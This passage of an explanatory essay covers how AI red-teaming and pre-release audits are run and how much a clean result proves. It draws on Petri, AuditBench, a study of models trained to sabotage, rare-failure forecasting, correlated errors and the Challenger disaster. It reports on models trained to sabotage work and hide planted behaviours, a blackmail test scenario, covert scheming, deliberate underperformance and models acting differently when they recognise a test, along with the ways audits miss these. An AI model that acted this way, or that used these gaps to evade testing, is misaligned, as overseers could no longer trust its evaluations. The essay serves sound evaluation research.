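A finding needs enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that records the prompt, the response, the attack method, a severity level and a link to the full conversation. Longpre proposes a standard form for outsiders to report flaws, so that companies can quickly reproduce and prioritise them.

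The platform sets severity by combining the category of harm the tester was aiming for with a score for how completely the model complied. This works for jailbreaks, but it can mishandle unforeseen failures, because the tester was not aiming for them and they may not fit any category. The form should therefore let testers choose "none of these" and describe what surprised them, and staff should ideally read those entries first.

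Ranking is difficult even when a failure fits a category. Williams and Scurrell would rank findings by severity, taking vulnerability into account, rather than by the number of incidents. One dangerous instruction to a child would then outrank many trivial errors, as it should, but a strict ranking by severity could have put sycophancy near the bottom, since most individual compliments do little harm. It seems better to record severity separately from the number of people a failure is likely to affect. If testers disagree about severity, the record should keep their separate ratings, because an average can hide that one group found a conversation much worse than everyone else did.

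Each finding also needs someone responsible for acting on it. Feffer and colleagues' questions for organisers include who is in charge of a fix and how the organisers will evaluate whether it works. If the same findings return with every new model, nobody has been answering these questions.

### Automated auditing

Human testers can hold only so many conversations. In automated auditing, one AI model tests another across a large number of simulated situations. Anthropic released a free tool for this, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The process works roughly as follows:

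1. A researcher writes a short instruction, or seed, describing a situation to explore. One Anthropic example gives the target model charge of a fictional company's email, to see whether it will resort to blackmail to preserve its goals.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a simulated scenario and writes the messages that the target receives.
3. The target responds, and the auditor continues the conversation, adapting to what has happened so far.
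4. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 of these, and the judge must cite particular messages to justify each score.
5. People read the most worrying transcripts and decide what to investigate next.

#### How often it works

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that attempted the same hidden-objective game as the human teams. It could talk to the model, search data and examine the model's internal workings. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers also ran many copies at once and pooled their findings. Another agent probed models more broadly for planted behaviours.

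In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who has a similar role in real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

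AuditBench gave an agent the harder job of identifying behaviours that models were trained to hide. It planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, then trained the models not to reveal them. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as success.

| Test | Auditor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective (Anthropic) | One agent | 13% of attempts |
| Hidden objective (Anthropic) | Many agents with pooled findings | 42% of attempts |
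| Planted behaviours (Anthropic) | Broad red-teaming agent | 7 of 10 behaviours |
| Saboteurs (Treutlein and colleagues) | Agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Saboteurs (Treutlein and colleagues) | Agent and a researcher | All 5 models identified correctly |
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Agent with ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts |

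These rates are not comparable, because the flaws and the rules differed. The AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do better. Even within AuditBench, the agent's average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model with a flaw that arose naturally.

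AuditBench also complicates the lesson about access, because the most successful tools worked without access to the model's internal workings. They used another model to generate many varied prompts for the target and returned the target's responses to the agent. Tools for examining the model's internals helped with some models and made results slightly worse with others. Agents may simply be bad at using such tools. In several cases they had relevant evidence but didn't work out what it meant.

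Anthropic's broad red-teaming agent has also found a tendency that nobody planted, which the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in Claude 4. One such discovery is weak evidence of the detection rate, but it shows that an automated audit can find behaviour unlikely to appear on a list of expected risks.

#### What gets lost in the averages

The saboteur test shows why people still need to read transcripts. For two of the three saboteurs, the agent's overall report did not flag the sabotage, and the average scores were similar to those of the benign models. The transcripts contained clear examples of sabotage, and the judge had almost always scored them correctly, but these examples were lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour.

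Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A score for "unprompted bizarre behavior" was particularly useful, perhaps because nobody has to know in advance what the behaviour will be. A company that looks only at average scores may miss a failure even when it already has a transcript showing it.

#### Seeds as a narrow brief

Seeds can narrow an automated audit, as a brief narrows a human one. The version of Petri used in AuditBench came with seeds mostly about high-stakes sabotage. When the researchers gave their agent summaries of Petri's results, the agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It became much better at finding models that agreed with users' mistakes, but it missed many cases it normally found of another planted behaviour, excessive concern for animals.

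Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as usual, and half of these agents used their questions to check ideas taken from Petri. Some agents also forced what they saw into a familiar category. One planted behaviour made a model more and more peppy as a conversation continued, and agents mistook this for sycophancy even though Petri's summaries described it directly.

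These results come from software, but they somewhat support letting human testers explore before they see earlier findings. For the same reason, a company should collect seeds from people outside the evaluation team and user complaints. Anthropic has also tried searching for whole categories of user questions that reliably lead a model to behave out of character, which depends less on somebody thinking of the right scenario.

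#### Shared assumptions

If the auditor, judge and target models all come from the same company, they may have the same blind spots. For example, if the company's training makes all its models treat mild flattery as ordinary politeness, the auditor may not probe for it and the judge may give it a low score. A human team has a similar problem, but its members did not all go through the same training process.

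Researchers have published little direct evidence of how often this happens. In the saboteur study, the researchers checked their models' behaviour with a judge based on the same model as the saboteurs. The judge still detected obvious sabotage, so a shared origin does not make a judge useless.

Using another company's model as auditor or judge should reduce the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models in 2025, and Petri's third version makes it easier to change the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. That makes the tool more independent organisationally, but users who keep the original seeds and scores will still share some of Anthropic's assumptions. When two judge models from different companies disagree about a transcript, a person should read it.

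The simulations can also be unconvincing. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easy it is to tell Petri's transcripts from real use. In tests of whether models cheat on coding tasks, the audits' average realism score was only 4.6%, rising to 32.8% when the auditor received real instructions, tools and code. A target model that recognises an audit may behave differently, so a clean result may be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

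### Whether red-teaming can assure anything

Feffer and colleagues wrote their criticism when governments were beginning to rely on red-teaming. An American executive order on AI mentioned it eight times but did not specify who should do it, how they should report their findings, or whether it was enough on its own. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises that differed in nearly all these respects, and only half led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. The researchers concluded that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

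Standards have improved somewhat since then. In July 2024, the American standards agency NIST published guidance on generative AI that names risks such as invented facts and leaks of sensitive data. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that companies can turn this guidance into objectives and pass marks, making red-teaming a proper form of measurement. But the guidance is voluntary, and pass marks are easiest to write for risks that are already known.

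Others have borrowed from cybersecurity, where red teams have a longer history. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) found that AI red teams often had no explicit way to hold anyone accountable, and proposed duties for both the company and the testers. For example, the company would protect good-faith testers from legal action, and both would agree on goals and reporting before starting. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed detailed specifications for red-teaming as projects for someone to take on.

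The criticism therefore still applies when a company offers "we red-teamed it" as proof of safety, but it is a much weaker argument against red-teaming itself. Even a loosely defined exercise is useful if it uncovers a new kind of failure. Making the process too formal also carries some risk. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier writers on red-teaming who warned that people may share less about a system's weaknesses if they think of the exercise as an audit.

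A modest standard could avoid much of this by requiring disclosure without prescribing the method. A company would publish the brief, the team's makeup, the hours spent, the access given and the number of distinct failures found, but withhold details that would help an attacker. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues drew up a question list that already includes most of these items. They also ask organisers to write down, before starting, which blind spots their team is likely to have.

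## Working out what a clean test result proves

If a company publishes its red team's brief, hours and findings, readers can judge how hard the team looked. But if the team found few or no failures, readers still can't tell how many remain. Three calculations using only simple algebra help with this. Each rests on assumptions, and when those assumptions fail, the model often looks safer than it is.

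### How many failures a clean result allows

Suppose staff run 10,000 test conversations and the model fails in none of them. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So staff can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. Over 100 million conversations, that rate would mean 30,000 failures.

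That number is an upper limit, and the true figure could be zero. But if a company reports only "no failures in 10,000 tests", most readers won't work out the limit for themselves.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a flawed model would pass every test. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company. The test sizes below include 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench (a widely used set of harmful requests), and 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of eight test sets Kaur examined.

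| True failure rate | Failures in 100 million conversations | Chance of passing 520 tests | Chance of passing 2,100 tests | Chance of passing 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A few hundred tests are therefore quite good at ruling out common failures but poor at ruling out rare ones. Kaur uses the first point to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. Kaur also compared a clean result with a single failure as evidence on whether a model fails at a given rate or at half that rate. With 520 prompts, the clean result is stronger evidence if the given rate is 1%, but if it is 0.01%, the single failure is about 26 times as strong. A company looking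 for a rare and serious harm shouldn't let hundreds of clean results outweigh one failure that staff can reproduce.

#### What the rule of three assumes

The rule assumes the tests are independent, but they seldom are. People tend to write test prompts in families by varying a template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the rest. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. If the 10,000 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 2,900 independent tests, and the ceiling would rise from 30,000 failures to just over 100,000. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

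Results can also be hard to interpret when evaluators run the same prompt several times. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, took five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. Kaur points out that readers cannot work out from this what share of the responses was harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) explains that a few clean runs don't show that a prompt is safe either. A prompt that causes a failure 5% of the time will produce no failures in ten runs about 60% of the time. The paper proposes using early results to predict which apparently clean prompts are worth running more times.

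The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some difference is expected, because the real queries came from ordinary users and the tests imitate attackers. But if nobody knows how the tests relate to real use, even 10,000 clean results can't put an upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

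Finally, a failure counts only if a person or an automated judge recognises it. If an automated judge misses half the failures it sees, the ceiling doubles to 60,000. OpenAI could have put the sycophantic version of GPT-4o through a million of its release tests without counting any flattery, because none of those tests scored for it.

#### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure. Their method has four steps:

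1. Staff choose a behaviour to look for and collect a sample of the queries they expect in use.
2. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's response will show the behaviour. They can do this by collecting many responses, or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
3. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line when these scores are plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries.
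4. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

For example, staff can run 1,000 test queries, measure how much worse the worst query in 1,000 is than the worst in 100, and use the difference to estimate the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. They also forecast whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their average error on these questions was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

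Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it gives a company false confidence. In the main misuse experiments, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The method can warn of a failure before anyone has seen one, which the rule of three cannot do. But Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, and going from 10,000 tests to 100 million conversations is a ten-thousandfold increase. They also assumed that queries in deployment would come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers would not adapt. And staff have to choose the behaviour at the first step, so the method cannot warn them of a failure that nobody has imagined.

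### Estimating how many problems remain unfound

Counting the distinct problems in a model requires a different calculation. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for two teams that test the same model separately. If one team finds n₁ problems, the other finds n₂, and m problems appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

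N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first team finds 20 problems and the second finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If its 15 problems are also a quarter of the total, there are 60 in all. Together the teams have found 30 different problems, so another 30 would remain.

This works only if finding a problem makes one team no more or less likely to find it than the other team's success would suggest by chance. Teams with similar training, tools and instructions will tend to find the same things. Suppose such teams again find 20 and 15 problems in a model that really has 60, but now share 10:

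| | 5 in common | 10 in common |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems found | 30 | 25 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 30 |
| Estimated number still unfound | 30 | 5 |
| True number still unfound | 30 | 35 |

The similar teams found fewer problems, but their estimate suggests that they have found nearly all of them. A manager looking at the second column might reasonably stop testing with more than half the problems still in the model.

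The estimate will instead be far too high if a manager tells one team to test medical questions and the other to test coding, because they will share few findings. The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. In the first example, an overlap of 4 would have given a total of 75, and 7 would have given about 43.

Record-keeping matters more here than the arithmetic. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), when two people inspect the same goods, the method needs counts of the defects each found alone and the defects both found. Many companies would lose this information by giving everyone a shared list of known problems. To keep it, the teams should work on the same version of the model and not see each other's findings until both have finished. Someone then has to decide which findings match. If one team reports flattery and the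 other reports agreement with users' mistakes, treating these as one problem will increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

A related method, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, uses the number of items that searchers have seen once and the number they have seen twice to estimate how many they have missed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses it to estimate how many useful changes to a language model's prompt a search has missed. According to the paper, the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what the search methods in use could have found. Similar limits apply to a safety team's estimates, so when the teams involved have searched the same areas, a low estimate is a weak reason to stop looking, though a high one is still a good reason to continue.

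### When two teams miss the same failures

Companies often add a second team in the hope that it will catch what the first one missed. If each team misses 20% of failures and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 20% and ρ at 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. The second team is still worth having, since 12% is better than 20%, but the failure rate is three times the 4% the company would expect if it assumed independence.

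The same correlation makes the estimate of remaining failures too low. If a model has 100 failures and two teams each find 80 but both miss the same 12, they have 72 in common. The capture-recapture formula then estimates the total as 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89. The teams have already found 88 between them, so the estimate implies that only one failure is left when there are 12.

To use the formula for joint misses, a company needs the correlation between the two teams' misses, which it can measure only on failures it already knows about. It can, for example, plant flaws in a model, as in the auditing games, and see which ones both teams miss. The correlation could easily be higher for failures nobody anticipated, because colleagues who share an idea of what can go wrong will overlook the same failures that fall outside it.

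#### Knight and Leveson's twenty-seven programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several programmers write separate programs to do the same job, and a majority vote among the programs decides the output. The method should be extremely reliable if the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

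Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only if it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

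Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

Programmers at different universities still made the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, about half of all the faults occurred in more than one program, and every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The programmers had found the same parts of the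 problem difficult, as they reported in a questionnaire, and had not copied each other.

The experiment has limits, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged most of them. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, the programs were short, and the result might not extend to other applications. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating facts about the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence where software must almost never fail.

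Writing a program is different from looking for failures in an AI model, so the factor of ten does not carry over to evaluation teams, but the reason for the shared mistakes probably does. A failure that is hard for one team to notice will be hard for the other too, however carefully a company keeps them apart. A second team will add most if it finds different things difficult, which is another argument for including people such as child psychologists.

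#### Correlated errors among language models

According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Companies have a similar reason to use several models as testers and judges in automated auditing. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

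The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. It compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected from random guessing.

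Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A company that chooses the best available models as auditors may therefore be choosing models with especially similar blind spots. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too.

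Later studies also found that models often make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models made predictions on 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

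For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but that answer could still lose the vote. This suggests that in safety testing, a company should not let several judge models outvote the one that flags a problem.

None of these studies tested models as safety auditors, and answering an exam question is different from noticing odd behaviour in a conversation. Still, their results make it unwise to count agreement between models as independent confirmation. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted in June 2026, raises this objection to Anthropic's assessment because most of the AI evaluators belonged to the same family as the model they judged. The critique argues that some of the conclusions are too confident, not that the model is unsafe.

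### Why repeating a test may not help

All three calculations assume that a test could in principle reveal a failure. Some tests don't bring out the ability or behaviour in question, so they will give a clean result however often staff run them.

#### Weak elicitation

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case of weak elicitation in cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better problem-solving method, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Running the original test a hundred times as often would have made the 5% estimate more precise without revealing what the model could do under better conditions.

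Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests can show the least a model is able to do but never the most. They accept a partial exception for misuse, because evaluators only have to find what attackers could find and may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safeguards. Those advantages shrink if the attackers are well funded or steal the model. Evaluators have no such advantage over a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

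Their conclusion is logically correct, but companies can still find out whether a particular test is weak. Kaur recommends using a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. If the testers can't get that model to show the ability, their failure to find it in the new model is very weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

Staff also need to know how often the method raises an alarm about an acceptable model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team of experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail against a new model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If they would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate in past attacks therefore doesn't make a clean result convincing by itself. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt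 in such an attack as a separate test. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, they count as one trial.

Companies build models that could serve as positive controls, but Kaur found that they almost never report how often their tests detect the tested ability in these models. A control is also less useful if the new model behaves differently when tested, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

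#### Unrealistic settings

A test can measure behaviour accurately in a setting that has little to do with real use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained two models not to act covertly, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions by the o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a varied set of tests. In OpenAI's test on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

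OpenAI measured the two results differently, so they are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand the gap between them. But a company that had run only the first set of tests might have believed it had nearly solved the problem, and repeating those tests many times could have made it more certain.

An artificial setting can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes simulated tests that followed the UK AI Security Institute's security incident in July 2026. A model that concludes the services around it are simulated may do things it would avoid if it thought they were real, and the test will then overstate the danger. If the model concludes that someone is testing its behaviour, it may be more careful than usual, and the test will understate the danger. Most of the models, in a majority of their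 runs, considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated. They often contradicted themselves about whether a service was real, so it is hard to tell what they were responding to.

#### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make an otherwise good test misleading. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only 1,000 of its 10,000 clean results would then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The ceiling on failures in 100 million conversations would rise from 30,000 to 300,000, and if the model recognised every test, the results would set no ceiling.

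*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model was scored by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families examined, the newest model scored highest.

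Getting these figures also required careful elicitation. The best questions for one model could work poorly on another, and using the same questions for every model could lower a model's score by as much as 0.08. The scores measure what models can recognise when asked, but nobody asks during an ordinary test, and the model may never consider the question.

Researchers can detect some spontaneous awareness of tests by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo Research, reported a rate of 20.6% in experimental models, after seeing rates of 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These percentages come from different tests and don't form a single trend, but in June 2026 Anthropic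 also found significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects the test's validity only if it changes the model's behaviour. In the robot-control simulations of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. This gap may exaggerate the effect of suspicion, because the most blatantly dangerous tasks are probably both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. In one case, a model followed a hazardous instruction even after reasoning that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse.

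OpenAI and Apollo have stronger evidence because they directly changed how aware a model was of being tested. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested from the model's written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. Their training against covert behaviour had also made the models more aware of tests, so part of the improvement may have come from that awareness.

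Awareness of being tested probably did not cause most of o3's improvement, at least if spoken awareness is a fair guide. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a summary from Apollo's side, reports that spoken awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, or about 2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by more than 12 points. Even if every newly aware response had avoided a covert action, most of the fall would remain unexplained.

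Models can recognise a test without writing that they have. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add a harmless kind of programming note only when it believed someone was testing it. The model sometimes added the notes without ever mentioning a test. This happens outside such experiments too. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was often aware of being evaluated without saying so. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could often still distinguish them from real use, according to a passage of Anthropic's system card that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. thezvi expects later models to recognise tests better and say so less. If so, evaluators could see models mentioning tests less often and wrongly conclude that the tests had improved.

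*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are partly separate. A high rate of recognition therefore does not by itself make a clean result worthless. Staff need to compare how the model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't, ideally on the same tasks.

A simpler check is to compare tests with real use. The developer of a model called Beam counted how often it mentioned being tested, in safety tests and in real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the two rates were similar except in the jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which the developer thought might be useful. Similar rates are mildly reassuring, though they can't rule out that the model recognizes tests without saying so. If the rate is much higher in the tests, staff should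 make the tests more realistic before running more.

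## Keeping procedures from hiding new kinds of failure

An evaluation team may keep running an unconvincing test only because the release procedure includes it. Staff who follow the procedure carefully can feel that they have done everything necessary, even when the results no longer match expectations. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how this happened twice at NASA, which lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. She calls the central process the normalisation of deviance, in which people see something unexpected, accept it, see it again, and come to regard it as normal.

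### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between them. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Each time they discovered damage to the rings, they found a reason to continue the flights.

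| Date | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977, ground test | The joint opened under pressure, though the design predicted that it would close | Thiokol expected no significant problems; NASA did not act on its own engineer's call for a redesign |
| November 1981, second flight | Erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
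| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and kept flying because a ring with 0.095 inches of damage had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985, launch at 53°F | Soot beyond the primary rings, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring that had never sealed, with erosion of 0.171 inches | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight |

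The April 1985 damage was almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, attributed this to the leak test before each flight. Technicians had tested the joints with compressed air at a pressure that let putty hide a ring that wasn't sealing, and they had since raised the pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that the damage had occurred in a nozzle joint. She argued that if the calculation had failed there, the similar calculation was also suspect for the joints between segments, including the one that failed on Challenger.

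The leak test contributed to the problem because its air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas shot through them onto the rings. When NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage or leakage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it reached 88%. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew the test could cause erosion, but they accepted the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure each joint passed.

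NASA's system for tracking problems also stopped working as a warning. In December 1985, the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol proposed closing the problem with the rings, although it had not fixed them. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the request, why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error and said it explained why the constraint did not come up as an open item in Challenger's review.

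### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −6°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would make the rings seal too slowly. On a conference call that evening, they recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones. Somebody asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers most opposed to launching, to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. A senior vice president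 told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend launching.

Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that its rockets were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not prove it absolutely. He realised only days later that the roles had switched. Hardy remembered an ordinary technical discussion in which anyone could speak, and he had said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objections. Both accounts may be accurate, since the burden of proof can shift without anyone ordering it.

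The participants compared the temperatures of only those flights on which rings had been damaged, and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, which they also had data for, they would have seen that damage occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above.

Early the next morning, a crew checking the launch pad for ice measured the surface of one booster at about 8°F. The launch rules set no limit for surface temperature, so the crew did not report it. Mulloy gave a similar reason for not telling more senior managers about the telephone conference. He explained that no launch rule had been broken and that, in his view, the people responsible for the boosters had resolved the issue.

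### Why the decisions seemed reasonable

Vaughan argues that the engineers and managers were not ignoring obvious danger, because the signs looked less alarming at the time than in hindsight. Some signs were mixed. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded they had solved the problem. Other signs were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. For example, Thiokol noted that the damaged flight of January 1985 had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the damage became so routine that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

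NASA stopped flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the schedule left no room for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers depended on the booster team for their analysis, so they tended to confirm the previous review's conclusion. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure obscured how serious the problem was even when nobody was hiding it. Following the review procedure also convinced people that they had done all they could.

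### Columbia and a dependent safety staff

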